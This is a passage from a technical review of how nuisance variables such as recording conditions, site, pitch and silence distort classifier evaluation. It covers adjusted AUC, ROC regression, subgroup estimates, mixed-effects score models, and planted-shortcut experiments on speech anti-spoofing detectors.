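In the two-site example, a positive that scores 1 at site one and a positive that scores 3 at site two are each at the 84th percentile among the negatives at its own site. The adjusted AUC is 0.76 however many positives each site has. The joint pneumonia network has a pooled AUC of 0.931, but its adjusted AUC is about 0.80 when the AUC within each hospital is weighted by that hospital's share of the pneumonia cases.

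The same calculation distinguishes the two invented detectors that had identical error rates on the recordings with a hum. Detector A, which responds to the property of interest, has an AUC of 0.9 both among recordings with the hum and among those without it, so its adjusted AUC is 0.9. Within each of these groups, Detector B gives every recording the same score, so its adjusted AUC is 0.5.

Splitting accuracy by hum would have missed the difference between the detectors, because both are 90% accurate with the hum and 90% accurate without it. They make different kinds of mistakes, since B has a miss rate of 0% and a false alarm rate of 100% with the hum, and the reverse without it. A subgroup report therefore needs the miss rate and false alarm rate in each group, or an AUC, and not just accuracy.

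The adjustment needs both classes at each value of the nuisance variable, so it cannot correct for subject in Verma's fake-news corpus. The adjusted curve is an average of the curves at each value of z, weighted by the number of positives at that value. This average summarizes the curves well when they are alike, but may describe none of them when they differ.

Adjusting for a covariate can lower the AUC a great deal. Janes and Pepe give an example in which the score and the covariate each predict the label well, with class means 1.5 standard deviations apart, but have a correlation of 0.9 within each class. The score's AUC is 0.86 overall but about 0.60 among items with the same covariate value. If the covariate is background noise, the lower figure is the one that matters. If it is legitimate evidence, such as a patient's age, the drop means only that the covariate already provided much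 of the information in the score.

### Adjustment, ROC regression and added value

Adjustment holds the covariate fixed, but an analyst may also want to know whether the classifier works better at some values than at others. ROC regression answers this by letting the curve itself depend on the covariate:

ROC_z(f) = g(α₀ + α₁g⁻¹(f) + α₂z + α₃z·g⁻¹(f)).

Here g is either the normal function Φ or the logistic function, which has a similar S shape. As z changes, α₂ moves the whole curve up or down. α₃ changes the curve's slope, so the covariate can matter more at low false alarm rates than at high ones. To fit the model, the analyst picks several false alarm rates, records whether each positive would count as a hit at each rate, and runs a regression on these yes/no results.

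In the two-site example, with g = Φ, both α₀ and α₁ are 1 and the other two coefficients are 0, because the shift of 2 affects both classes alike. If the positives at site two scored only 0.5 above its negatives, α₂ would be −0.5 and the AUC there would fall to 0.64. The formula in Ghosal (2025), in *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation*, makes the condition explicit. When the scores of both classes are normal and their means change linearly with a covariate x, the AUC at x is

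AUC_x = Φ((d + δx)/√(σ₁² + σ₀²)),

where d is the class gap at x = 0, σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the two classes, and δ is the difference between the slopes of the two means. If the covariate moves both classes by the same amount, δ is 0 and the AUC is the same everywhere.

A third use of a covariate is as a predictor in its own right. The analyst fits one model that predicts the label from the covariate and another that uses both the covariate and the score, then compares their ROC curves. The difference is the added value of the score. In the two-site example, with the best possible combination of site and score, the three methods give these results:

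| Method | Question | 36% and 83% positive | 50% positive at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | How well does the score separate items from the same site? | AUC 0.76 | AUC 0.76 |
| ROC regression | Does the separation differ between the sites? | No (α₂ = α₃ = 0) | No (α₂ = α₃ = 0) |
| Added value | How much better do site and score together do than the site alone? | AUC rises from 0.74 to 0.85 | AUC rises from 0.50 to 0.76 |

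The added value is the relevant figure for a hospital that wants the best predictions from everything it knows, while the adjusted AUC is relevant to someone who wants to know whether a classifier has learned to recognise a disease. Janes and Pepe warn that one may be high while the other is low, so neither can substitute for the other.

Janes and colleagues apply these methods to a study of hearing tests on newborns, with 4,907 measurements from healthy ears and 149 from impaired ones. Among the healthy ears, readings from the DPOAE test fell with age, so they adjusted for age and sex and found an AUC of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.68). In a ROC regression, the test appeared more accurate in older babies, but the interval for the age coefficient ran from −0.010 to 0.100, which includes zero. There were too few impaired ears to tell whether accuracy depends on age, and most subgroup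 comparisons have the same problem.

### Comparing subgroups at one threshold

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a system's performance separately for different groups of people. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) argue that designing one involves many choices that affect the results, such as the measure of performance, and that evaluators should document these choices.

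*meval* (2025) describes a software toolbox for analyses of this kind and tries it on chest X-rays. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network on the MIMIC-CXR collection and tested it on 1,757 images, selected to include enough patients from each of five racial groups. For the label "no finding", which marks a healthy X-ray, a false alarm means that the network calls a sick patient healthy. The false alarm rate differed significantly between racial groups, but the AUC did not. The ROC curves for white and Black patients were similar, but the same threshold put the two groups at different points along them, as in the two-site example with its threshold of 1.5. A fix would therefore begin with the threshold, whereas a network that ranked one group's X-rays less well would need better training or better data. The AUCs may still differ, though, because a test set of this size can miss a real difference.

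Sutariya and Petersen found that accuracy on a collection of skin images differed between subgroups mainly because malignant cases were more common in some than in others. Precision and the F1 score also depend on the share of positives, as in Verma's tests on new subjects, but the AUC, miss rate and false alarm rate don't.

Testing more subgroups raises the chance of a false positive. If there are no real differences, 20 independent subgroup tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. Sutariya and Petersen correct for this and reduce the number of tests by comparing each group with its opposite instead of with every other group. They compare women under 25 with men aged 25 or over, for example, which leaves out young men and older women. The test may find a real difference, but it can't show whether sex or age explains it.

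### Small and overlapping groups

Splitting a test set by several attributes can leave very few cases in each group. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, examined a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Of 5,000 patients in a test set, 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and only 6 were Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 groups formed by sex, age band and ethnicity, eight had fewer than 10 patients and nearly half had fewer than 25. If a model makes one error in ten cases, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

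The usual responses are to drop the small groups or to merge them into "other". A better one is to let each group borrow information from the rest. In the simplest version, described by Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, the estimate for a group is

γ × (the group's own result) + (1 − γ) × (the result a regression predicts for it), with γ = σ²/(σ² + v).

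Here v is the sampling variance of the group's own result, and σ² is the variance of the groups' true results around the regression. If true accuracies are near 50% and have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a group with 100 test items gets a γ of 0.8, so its estimate comes mostly from its own result. With 25 items, γ is 0.5. With 6 items, γ is 0.19, so the estimate comes mostly from the other groups.

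Herlihy and colleagues use a more flexible regression, with a term for each attribute, such as being Hispanic, and one for each of the 32 combinations. A penalty pushes terms towards zero unless the data support them. With no penalty the method returns the raw results, and with a very large one it gives every group the same value. They had drawn the 5,000 patients from 73,988 hospital admissions, so they could compare the estimates with the true values. The estimates were much closer to the truth than the raw results, especially in groups of 25 or fewer, and the confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower while still containing the true values often enough. Two older methods that pull results towards a common average did about as well.

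How much data from other groups can improve one group's estimate depends on what the analyst knows about that group. Kawano and colleagues estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 language model on 34 types of task, using about 27 questions for each. The typical error of the raw estimates was 8.2 percentage points. Moving the estimates towards a common average barely reduced the error, but using the difficulty of the questions for earlier models and the grouping of tasks into benchmarks reduced it to 5.9 points.

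Borrowing data across groups can hide shortcuts, because the cases that reveal them are often in the smallest groups. All of detector B's errors, for example, fall in the two smallest of the four groups formed by hum and label. A regression with one term for the label and one for the hum, weighted by the number of items, would predict an error rate of 10% in all four groups. It needs an extra term for each combination of hum and label to show the true rates of 0% and 100%, so an analyst who leaves those terms out to save data will miss the shortcut.

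A test set with many items can also be a small sample if the items come from few people. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed 4,282 snippets of speech that researchers had run through five commercial speech recognisers, from Google, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple. All five made the most errors on Black men, followed by Black women, white men and white women. An analysis that treated every snippet as independent found that particular combinations of race and gender had an extra effect beyond the separate effects of each (p below 0.001). But the snippets came from only 105 speakers, and one person's snippets tend to be easy or hard together. After averaging each speaker's errors, they still found differences by race and by gender, but no longer had evidence of the extra effect. The 581,480 pairs in the speaker-verification table also come from no more than 1,251 people, so the small difference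 between an EER of 0.11% and one of 0.13% deserves little trust.

### Unequal results from a good model

Subgroup error rates can be hard to interpret even when they are exact. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best possible model will usually perform differently in different groups. Suppose that in one group half the people have a 5% risk of a disease and half have a 95% risk, while in another group the risks are 40% and 60%. A model that knows each person's risk exactly, and predicts the disease whenever the risk is above 50%, is right 95% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second. More training can't close the gap, because the cases in the second group are harder to predict. Similarly, a speech detector may make more errors on noisy recordings because the noise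 covers up the evidence, even if the detector doesn't use the noise itself.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a comparison that allows for differences in difficulty. The analyst weights the whole test set so that some control variable, such as the input features, has the same distribution as in the subgroup. The subgroup's performance minus this weighted performance is the part of the gap that the control variable doesn't explain. In the example, weighting the test set to match the second group's risks of 40% and 60% gives an accuracy of 60%, the same as in that group, so the difference in risks explains the whole gap.

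The right variable to control for when comparing error rates between groups depends on how the groups differ. For a model that doesn't see group membership, controlling for the input features explains the gap in error rates if the groups have different inputs but the same relation between input and label. If the groups differ only in how common positives are, controlling for the label explains it. If the relation between input and label differs in some other way, neither control is enough in general.

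They tested the method on American census data, split by race and ethnicity. The input features explained much of the difference in performance between groups when the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, but generally not when it was to predict who had public health insurance. On the insurance task, giving the model each person's race or ethnicity improved its predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the link between the inputs and the label differed between groups.

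An error gap that remains after controlling for inputs is therefore informative, but one that disappears may still reflect a poor model. If two groups differ only in their inputs, any model that ignores group membership, even a very poor one, will show no gap once the analyst controls for those inputs. A model that fails on rare inputs because it saw too few of them in training will look the same as one that faces inputs nobody could classify well.

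None of these corrections helps if the test data misrepresent the people or recordings the classifier will be used on. Pfohl and colleagues show that when inclusion in the data depends on both the label and either the input or the group, a model can fit the observed data as well as possible for every group and still be systematically wrong in the wider population. Collecting more of the same data doesn't help, as Kawano and colleagues showed with PRISM, a set of 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated for satisfaction. When they made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as the others, the error in the estimated satisfaction persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

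## How are classifier scores regressed on nuisance variables?

An analyst can regress the scores on the nuisance variables using all the test items together, instead of splitting the test set into ever smaller groups. The regression separately estimates the average change in score associated with each variable. Its outcome is the score itself, whereas ROC regression puts the covariate into the formula for the ROC curve.

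### The equation

Sahidullah and colleagues write the score of test item i as

s_i = μ + d·y_i + β·u_i + b_i + ε_i.

The label y_i is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. The nuisance variables of the item are in u_i, for example a 1 if two recordings come from the same video and a 0 if they don't. The other terms are:

- μ, the mean score of negatives whose nuisance variables are all 0
- d, the class gap, here the amount by which positives outscore negatives with the same nuisance values
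- β, a coefficient for each nuisance variable, which is the change in score when that variable rises by 1 and everything else stays the same
- b_i, a random effect, which is the amount by which the item's group, such as its speaker, tends to score above or below average
- ε_i, the residual, which is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

The first three are fixed effects, single numbers that apply to every item. The software estimates them together with the variances of b and ε. A linear mixed-effects model is a linear regression with both fixed and random effects.

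Sahidullah and colleagues fitted this model to the cosine similarities behind the eight speaker-verification error rates in the previous section.

| Term | Estimate |
|---|---|
| μ, mean for two speakers who differ in gender and country | 0.008 |
| d, class gap | 0.534 |
| Both recordings from the same video | +0.171 |
| Same gender | +0.009 |
| Same country | +0.011 |
| Standard deviation between speakers | 0.033 |
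| Standard deviation of the residual | 0.106 |

The third estimate means that two clips of the same person score 0.171 higher, on average, if they come from the same YouTube video than if they come from different ones. That is about a third of the class gap. The person is the same in both cases, so the extra similarity must come from something else the clips share.

Adding the terms gives the average score for any kind of pair. Two clips of one person from different videos average 0.008 + 0.534 + 0.009 + 0.011 = 0.562, which includes the gender and country terms because both clips show the same person. Two clips from one video average 0.733. Clips of two different people of the same gender and country average 0.028. The difference between the class means is 0.534 in the hardest test list and 0.725 in the easiest, where every positive pair comes from one video and every negative pair differs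 in gender and country.

The recording coefficient describes only same-speaker pairs, because no different-speaker pair in this test comes from a single video. The gender and country coefficients come only from different-speaker pairs. The gender estimate looks too small, because the EER rose from 0.83% to 2.63% when the impostors had the same gender as well as the same country, and a shift of 0.009 in the mean score can't raise it that much.

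### Why regress scores instead of errors

An analyst could instead record whether each decision was right or wrong and regress that on the same variables, but the result would then depend on the threshold. Suppose that scores are normally distributed around the averages above, with a standard deviation of 0.111, which combines the speaker and residual variation. At a threshold of 0.4, the miss rate is 7.2% for clips from different videos and 0.1% for clips from one video. At a threshold of 0.2, it is below 0.1% for both. The analyst would find a large effect of the recording at a threshold of 0.4 and almost none at 0.2, although the average scores differ by 0.171 in both cases.

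Thresholding also discards information. If a system is wrong on 1% of trials, 99 of every 100 outcomes are recorded as correct, but each score still shows how close the item came to the threshold.

A regression also shows which class's scores moved, which can't be determined from a change in the EER alone. In the speaker-verification model, the recording coefficient raises the scores of positives, and the gender and country coefficients raise the scores of negatives.

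Errors are what a customer or an operator experiences, and they are easier to compare between systems than score shifts are. A shift of 0.171 in a cosine similarity and a shift of 6 in a log-likelihood ratio are on different scales, so the analyst has to divide each by its own class gap or standard deviation before comparing them.

### Why repeated speakers need a random effect

Ordinary regression assumes that the residuals of different items are independent. Trials that share a speaker violate this assumption, as did the speech snippets that Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed. *On the limits of automatic speaker verification* (González Hautamäki, Hautamäki and Kinnunen, 2019) explains that a model that ignores such groups may still predict scores reasonably well, but conclusions drawn from it about which variables matter can be unreliable.

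The random effect gives each speaker an offset, which the model treats as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0. The model estimates a single variance for these offsets, which measures how much they vary in the wider population the speakers came from. Giving each speaker a separate fixed coefficient would add more than a thousand parameters and describe only those speakers.

The variances in the speaker-verification table show how much the repetition matters. The share of the leftover variance that comes from the speaker is

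ρ = 0.033² / (0.033² + 0.106²) = 0.09.

The 290,743 same-speaker pairs come from at most 1,251 people, or about 232 pairs each. If each person contributes n items and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent items. Here that factor is about 21, so the pairs estimate the mean same-speaker score about as precisely as 13,600 independent pairs would. A standard error that treats the pairs as independent is too small by a factor of more than 4.

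This penalty applies to averages and to variables that differ between speakers, such as gender. For a variable that changes within one speaker's trials, such as whether two clips share a video, the random effect can make the estimate more precise, because the model compares each speaker's trials with one another.

### Noise, silence and attack types in anti-spoofing

For the ASVspoof 2019 data, Sahidullah and colleagues used the score of their nuisance classifier, ℓ, as the predictor. A higher ℓ means that the measured noise or share of non-speech is more typical of genuine speech. They gave each class its own slope and added a second random effect, c, for the type of attack, meaning the synthesis or conversion system that made the recording:

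- artificial speech: s = μ + β_art·ℓ + b + c + ε
- genuine speech: s = μ + d + β_gen·ℓ + b + c + ε.

They fitted the model to two detectors. The older one uses Gaussian mixtures and hand-designed features of the sound spectrum. The newer one, AASIST, is a neural network that works directly on the waveform.

| | Older detector, signal-to-noise ratio | Older detector, non-speech | AASIST, signal-to-noise ratio | AASIST, non-speech |
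|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class gap d | 2.83 | 1.47 | 9.49 | 7.63 |
| Slope for genuine speech | −0.38 | 3.78 | −0.18 | 3.89 |
| Slope for artificial speech | 0.07 | −2.67 | −0.07 | −1.49 |
| Variance between speakers | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Variance between attack types | 8.57 | 9.05 | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Residual variance | 2.69 | 2.66 | 2.03 | 2.02 |

Because the slopes differ by class, d is the gap only for recordings with ℓ = 0, whose nuisance value is equally common in both classes. For other values of ℓ, the gap is d + (β_gen − β_art)ℓ. With the older detector and non-speech as the nuisance variable, the gap is 1.47 + 6.45ℓ. It is 2.76 for recordings whose share of non-speech is 1.2 times as common in genuine speech (ℓ = 0.2), and 0.18 for those with the reverse ratio (ℓ = −0.2).

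If a detector relied on silence, recordings with a share of non-speech typical of genuine speech should get higher scores whether they were genuine or artificial. The regression shows a clear association between scores and silence, but both detectors follow this pattern only for genuine speech. For artificial speech, the slopes on non-speech are negative. The attack term, c, may explain part of this. Attack systems probably differ in how much silence they produce, and the model assigns most of the difference between systems to c, so the slope mainly reflects variation among recordings from the same system.

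A slope gives the change in score for one unit of ℓ, and ℓ varies much more for noise than for non-speech. Its standard deviations are 1.739 and 0.162, if the published spreads are standard deviations and not variances. A change of one standard deviation then moves the older detector's scores for genuine speech by about the same amount for noise (0.66) and non-speech (0.61). For AASIST the figures are 0.31 and 0.63. Sahidullah and colleagues conclude from the larger slopes that non-speech influences the scores more than noise does, which these figures support better for AASIST than for the older detector.

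The variances between attack types are easier to interpret. For the older detector, they are 86 to 100 times the variance between speakers. In the signal-to-noise model, the standard deviation between attack types is 2.93, slightly more than the class gap of 2.83. An attack type one standard deviation above average therefore gets a higher mean score than genuine speech, and under a normal distribution about one type in six would be at least that hard to detect. For AASIST, the standard deviation between attack types is 1.65 and the class gap is 9.49. Evaluators would therefore learn more about how well the older detector works by collecting more kinds of attack than by collecting more speakers.

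### Two decades of face recognition

Face-recognition researchers were using such regressions by the mid-2000s. In 2004 Givens, Beveridge and Draper related eleven characteristics of people and their photographs, such as age, glasses and expression, to the performance of several algorithms. They analysed both the similarity scores and whether the algorithm ranked the right person first, and the two analyses broadly agreed. Changes in whether the eyes were open affected all the algorithms similarly, while race affected different algorithms differently. Beveridge, Givens and colleagues (2006), in *Linear and Generalized Linear Models for Analyzing Face Recognition Performance*, set out the options: linear models for scores, generalized linear models for yes/no outcomes, and generalized linear mixed models for yes/no outcomes with repeated measurements. In the last of these, if p is the probability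 that the algorithm accepts a true match,

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β·u + b,

where b is again a random effect, usually for the person in the photograph.

Modelling outcomes again requires choosing a threshold. In *Repeated Measures GLMM Estimation of Subject-Related and False Positive Threshold Effects*, Givens, Beveridge and colleagues (2005) repeated a test on 1,072 pairs of photographs at seven false alarm rates, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and included the false alarm rate in the model. The effects of gender, age and a fringe over the forehead all changed with the false alarm rate, so reporting results at a single rate would have shown only part of each effect.

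A later study shows why the random effect was necessary, because each person contributed many pairs. Colorado State University's *Face Recognition Grand Challenge Study* compared 8 photographs of each of 351 people with 16 others of the same person, giving 128 matching pairs per person for each of three algorithms. *Factors that Influence Algorithm Performance* (Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues, 2009) reports that the hit rate varied more with characteristics of the people and images than between the two best algorithms. Almost no characteristic affected all three algorithms in the same way. People were easier to recognise if they had smiled in the photograph used to enrol them.

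Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues (2013), in *Introduction to Face Recognition and Evaluation of Algorithm Performance*, found that when a face recognition algorithm works well, differences between people are the main source of variation in its hit rate. In the anti-spoofing results, by contrast, speakers hardly mattered, probably because a face or voice recogniser measures identity, which is irrelevant to detecting artificial speech.

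In a regression, a variable can also appear to have an effect that is really due to something else. Beveridge and colleagues had found that recognition failed more often on images with a high edge density, meaning many sharp changes in brightness across the face. This was hard to act on because nobody knew how a photographer should control edge density. A follow-up in Phillips, Flynn and colleagues (2009), *Overview of the Multiple Biometrics Grand Challenge*, tested whether the cause was lighting or focus. The researchers used photographs of 68 people under 24 kinds of lighting to build a measure of how far the light came from the side. They also built a better measure of focus. They fitted models with and without each variable and compared how well the models predicted which matches would fail. Lighting accounted for the effect of edge density, and focus made little or no difference.

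The researchers mostly studied matching pairs at first. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *It's About the Face Impostor Distribution*, turned to pairs of different people in 1,401 handheld videos. At a single threshold that gave an overall false alarm rate of 10%, one algorithm's rate ranged from 1% to 43% depending on where the two videos were filmed. Pairs filmed in the same week had an average rate of 22%, against 9% for pairs filmed in different weeks, so shared recording conditions can also make different people look alike, an effect the speaker-verification data could not measure. In most cases a change of conditions both shifted and stretched the distribution of scores, and an ordinary regression coefficient captures only the shift.

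### Disguised voices and missed speakers

González Hautamäki and colleagues applied the method to speaker verification, using recordings of 60 people who read sentences in their natural voice and then tried to sound old or like a child. The disguises increased errors. For women, the EER of a neural-network system rose from 1.7% to 17.1% with the old voice. The researchers modelled only the scores of same-speaker pairs. These scores were log-likelihood ratios, so a score above 0 favours the same speaker. The model included random slopes, which let the effect of each disguise vary from person to person. The table gives the results for an older statistical system.

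| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, natural voice | 4.42 | 7.03 |
| Change with the old voice | −5.97 | −8.04 |
| Standard deviation of that change between speakers | 2.84 | 3.65 |
| Change with the child voice | −8.39 | −11.02 |
| Standard deviation of that change between speakers | 2.83 | 5.99 |

When a woman switches from her natural voice to an old-sounding one, her score falls by 5.97 on average, from 4.42 to −1.55, so the evidence now favours a different speaker. Based on the random slope, the change would lie between −11.5 and −0.4 for 95% of women, so the switch barely lowers the score for some of them.

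To explain the drop, González Hautamäki and colleagues replaced disguise in the model with acoustic distances, such as the difference in average pitch between the two recordings. They chose from 15 distances, adding whichever improved the fit most at each step. Pitch was the first one added for both sexes. For women, each hertz of difference lowered the older system's score by 0.093, so a difference of 50 hertz lowered it by 4.65, enough to bring the score of an average pair with no other acoustic differences from 4.29 to below zero. Neither system takes pitch as an input, but the researchers expected a connection because pitch, especially high pitch, alters the sound spectrum that the systems use.

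In 2020 González Hautamäki and Kinnunen repeated the analysis on VoxCeleb to find out why a neural-network system misses target speakers who aren't disguising their voices. A mismatch in average pitch was again the most important factor, followed by mismatches in the formants, the resonant frequencies of the vocal tract. This suggests that the effect of pitch isn't limited to acted voices.

In *Causal reasoning for algorithmic fairness in voice controlled cyber-physical systems*, Fenu, Marras and colleagues (2023) tried to predict whether the system had ever accepted an impostor as a given speaker, using more than twenty characteristics of that speaker's voice. Linear models predicted this poorly, while random forests, which combine many decision trees, were nearly perfect. But the researchers tested the forests on the speakers they had fitted them to, and a random forest can memorize its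 training data, so the near-perfect fit is weak evidence that the true relationship is non-linear. Pitch and the formants again ranked highest. Gender ranked low, but it was strongly correlated with pitch, and a model that contains both may attribute the effect of one to the other.

The equation also assumes that the effects of different variables add together. *InterBias-SV* (2026) tests this for error rates by comparing the combined effect of two conditions with the sum of their separate effects. For systems trained to recognise speakers, the average departure from additivity in three experiments was between 0.002 and 0.009, which is small next to average EERs of 0.098 to 0.181. The departures were positive in 34% to 62% of the combinations, so the average is small partly because positive and negative departures cancel out. *InterBias-SV* also notes that a system can pass this test and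 still perform badly, since one that fails under every condition has little room for an interaction.

### Running the analysis

An evaluator who wants to repeat this kind of analysis can follow these steps:

1. Build a table with one row per test item, containing the score, the label, the nuisance variables and every group the item belongs to, such as its speaker, sentence or attack type. For speaker pairs, list both people. The equation of Sahidullah and colleagues has one speaker term, but a different-speaker pair involves two speakers.
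2. Choose the nuisance variables from knowledge of how the data came about, and check whether each one varies within both classes. If it varies in only one, its coefficient describes only that class.
3. Look for variables that nearly duplicate each other. A common check is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a variable's variation that the other variables explain. Fenu and colleagues removed variables with a factor above 5, which means that the others explained more than 80% of the variation.
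4. Decide which effects may differ between classes or groups, and give those their own slopes. Start with a random effect for each kind of group, and drop one if its variance turns out to be very small, as González Hautamäki and colleagues did for sentences in their acoustic model.
5. Fit the model, for example with the lme4 package for the R language, then fit it again without the variable of interest. A likelihood-ratio test compares the two, as does the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. In a test set with tens of thousands of pairs almost every variable is statistically significant, so the size of the effect matters more than the p-value.
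6. Put the coefficients on a common scale by multiplying each one by the standard deviation of its variable and dividing by the class gap. Report the variances of the random effects with them.
7. Check the fit. Plot the residuals against a normal distribution, compare their spread in the two classes, and use the fitted equation to predict the error rate of each subgroup. The last check would have exposed the problem with the gender coefficient in the speaker-verification model, which implies an EER of about 0.8% for the hardest pairs when the observed rate was 2.63%.

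## What happens to scores when a nuisance variable is changed on purpose?

A regression describes data as the analyst found them. If recordings with little silence get low scores, the detector may be responding to the silence, or those recordings may come from an attack system that the detector recognizes for another reason. An experimenter can separate these explanations with an intervention, a deliberate change to one property of the data with everything else held fixed. Pfungst did this when he put blinders on Clever Hans. The experiment is easier with software, because the experimenter can run the same recording through the same detector with and without the change.

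### A music classifier that followed the tempo

Sturm (2014), in *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"*, applied Pfungst's approach to programs that label music. *On horses in MIR* (2014) defines a "horse" as a system that seems capable of a remarkable human feat but works by using irrelevant characteristics that go with the right answers. *How music listening programs can be easily fooled*, Sturm's account for general readers, describes a program that sorted music into seven rhythms with 88% accuracy. Rhythm was strongly correlated with tempo in the test collection, so a program could do well by estimating tempo alone. When Sturm slightly changed the tempo of the test recordings, accuracy fell to chance. Sturm didn't mean "horse" as an insult, since a program that follows tempo may be good enough for some applications.

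Gouyon, Sturm and colleagues (2014), in *On Evaluation Validity in Music Autotagging*, turned the idea into a general test. They define an irrelevant transformation as a change that leaves a listener's description of the recording the same and does not make the altered recordings differ systematically from the training data in the features the system uses. For one trained system, they look for a set of such changes that lowers its accuracy to chance and another set that raises it to nearly perfect. If both exist, accuracy is a poor guide to the system's ability, because that ability did not change. They tested three leading systems on detecting singing in a track and concluded that the standard evaluation was not a valid measure of any of them.

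This search can pick a different change for every recording, so it shows that a result is fragile but not why. Sturm's tempo experiment also identifies the cause, because it changed one known variable that predicted the label.

### Planting a shortcut in the training data

Sturm altered only test recordings. In 2023, Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues, in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, altered training recordings as well, to see what anti-spoofing detectors learn when someone plants a shortcut. Sahidullah and colleagues extended the experiment. Both papers use the ASVspoof 2019 recordings, with genuine speech as the positive class, and make one of five changes:

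- **MP3 coding:** compress the file at a random bit rate between 16 and 256 kilobits per second, then decode it.
- **Noise:** add white noise at a random signal-to-noise ratio between 0 decibels, where the noise is as strong as the speech, and 30 decibels, where it is faint.
- **Loudness:** scale the whole recording to a random loudness within an 18-decibel range.
- **Non-speech removal:** replace a proportion of the stretches without speech with zeros.
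- **μ-law coding:** round each sample to one of 255 levels, as in digital telephony.

None of these makes a voice more or less human. The researchers kept the labels, the number of files, and each detector's design and training procedure the same. They divided the data into four subsets (genuine training, artificial training, genuine test and artificial test) and chose which to alter.

| Configuration | Recordings altered |
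|---|---|
| Original | None |
| Matched | All |
| Mismatched | Both classes, but only in training or only in the test |
| Intensified | One class, the same one in training and the test |
| Inverted | One class in training and the other class in the test |

The matched configuration is the control, which measures how much harder the task becomes when a change damages every recording equally. The mismatched configurations simulate using a detector in unfamiliar conditions. The change predicts the correct label in the intensified configurations and the wrong label in the inverted ones.

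The older detector from the previous section had an EER of 7.92% on the original data. The neural detector is again AASIST, trained with RawBoost, which adds random distortions to the training recordings. The table gives EERs in percent. In the mismatched column, the first figure is for changes made only in training and the second is for changes made only in the test. In the intensified and inverted columns, the first figure is for detectors trained with altered genuine recordings and the second is for detectors trained with altered artificial recordings.

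| Detector and change | Matched | Intensified | Inverted | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, MP3 | 12.23 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 99.99 / 97.85 | 22.49 / 44.83 |
| Older, noise | 23.59 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 99.98 / 99.99 | 43.51 / 52.55 |
| Older, loudness | 8.22 | 7.61 / 7.83 | 8.44 / 9.00 | 7.73 / 8.70 |
| Older, non-speech | 31.79 | 2.40 / 0.57 | 81.67 / 90.53 | 11.62 / 65.10 |
| Older, μ-law | 8.69 | 0.41 / 0.38 | 78.79 / 82.02 | 11.62 / 8.30 |
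| Neural, MP3 | 3.12 | 0.88 / 0.52 | 35.96 / 36.03 | 2.31 / 3.71 |
| Neural, noise | 4.05 | 0.22 / 0.01 | 99.82 / 99.95 | 3.50 / 14.71 |
| Neural, loudness | 2.98 | 2.20 / 1.32 | 7.79 / 9.88 | 2.31 / 2.31 |
| Neural, non-speech | 1.62 | 1.33 / 0.56 | 1.90 / 27.06 | 1.54 / 1.62 |
| Neural, μ-law | 1.88 | 1.98 / 1.62 | 2.26 / 1.64 | 1.84 / 1.78 |

When every recording had noise, the older detector's EER tripled to 23.59%, because noise covers up evidence. When only the genuine recordings had noise, in both training and the test, its EER was 0.00%. The voices were no easier to tell apart, but the detector could identify the genuine recordings by their noise. When the genuine recordings had noise in training but the artificial ones had it in the test, the EER was 99.98%, so nearly all the artificial recordings outscored nearly all the genuine ones. Reversing the sign of the scores would make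 the detector almost perfect on that test.

Most of the attack systems in the test don't appear in training, so an EER of 0% on this database would normally look like excellent generalisation. Sahidullah and colleagues conclude that a 0% error rate does not mean that a task is solved.

Changes in loudness hardly affected the older detector. The neural detector was also unaffected by μ-law coding, and its EER stayed under 10% when the loudness was inverted. But it was as vulnerable to noise as the older one, even though RawBoost adds noise to its training recordings. The effect of MP3 coding was in between, with an EER of about 36% when inverted. Shim and colleagues had also tested two neural detectors, but their table gives identical error rates for both in every row, probably by mistake, so the comparison relies on the later figures.

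### Changing the test for a detector trained on ordinary data

The planted shortcuts show what a detector can learn from a perfect cue. To find out what detectors learn from the unaltered database, Sahidullah and colleagues trained them on the original recordings and altered one class in the test data.

| EER in percent | Older, artificial altered | Older, genuine altered | Neural, artificial altered | Neural, genuine altered |
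|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 4.01 | 61.26 | 1.62 | 3.96 |
| Noise | 21.06 | 32.28 | 1.06 | 13.27 |
| Loudness | 8.28 | 8.32 | 1.52 | 2.38 |
| Non-speech | 1.82 | 87.18 | 1.56 | 1.82 |
| μ-law | 4.72 | 12.92 | 1.62 | 1.60 |

Removing non-speech from the artificial recordings improved the older detector's EER from 7.92% to 1.82%, while removing it from the genuine ones raised the EER to 87.18%. Both results occur because removing non-speech lowers a recording's score, whether the voice is genuine or artificial. Nobody planted this shortcut, and it is consistent with the nuisance classifier's ability to separate the two classes by their share of non-speech alone.

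Noise affected the older detector differently, raising its EER whichever class received it. This suggests that the noise hid evidence and brought the two classes' scores closer together. Removing non-speech made no difference to the neural detector, but adding noise to genuine recordings raised its EER to 13.27%.

### The class gap under a planted shortcut

To see which class's scores moved, both papers also regress the scores on the changes. They use a version of the mixed-effects model from the previous section, without separate speaker effects:

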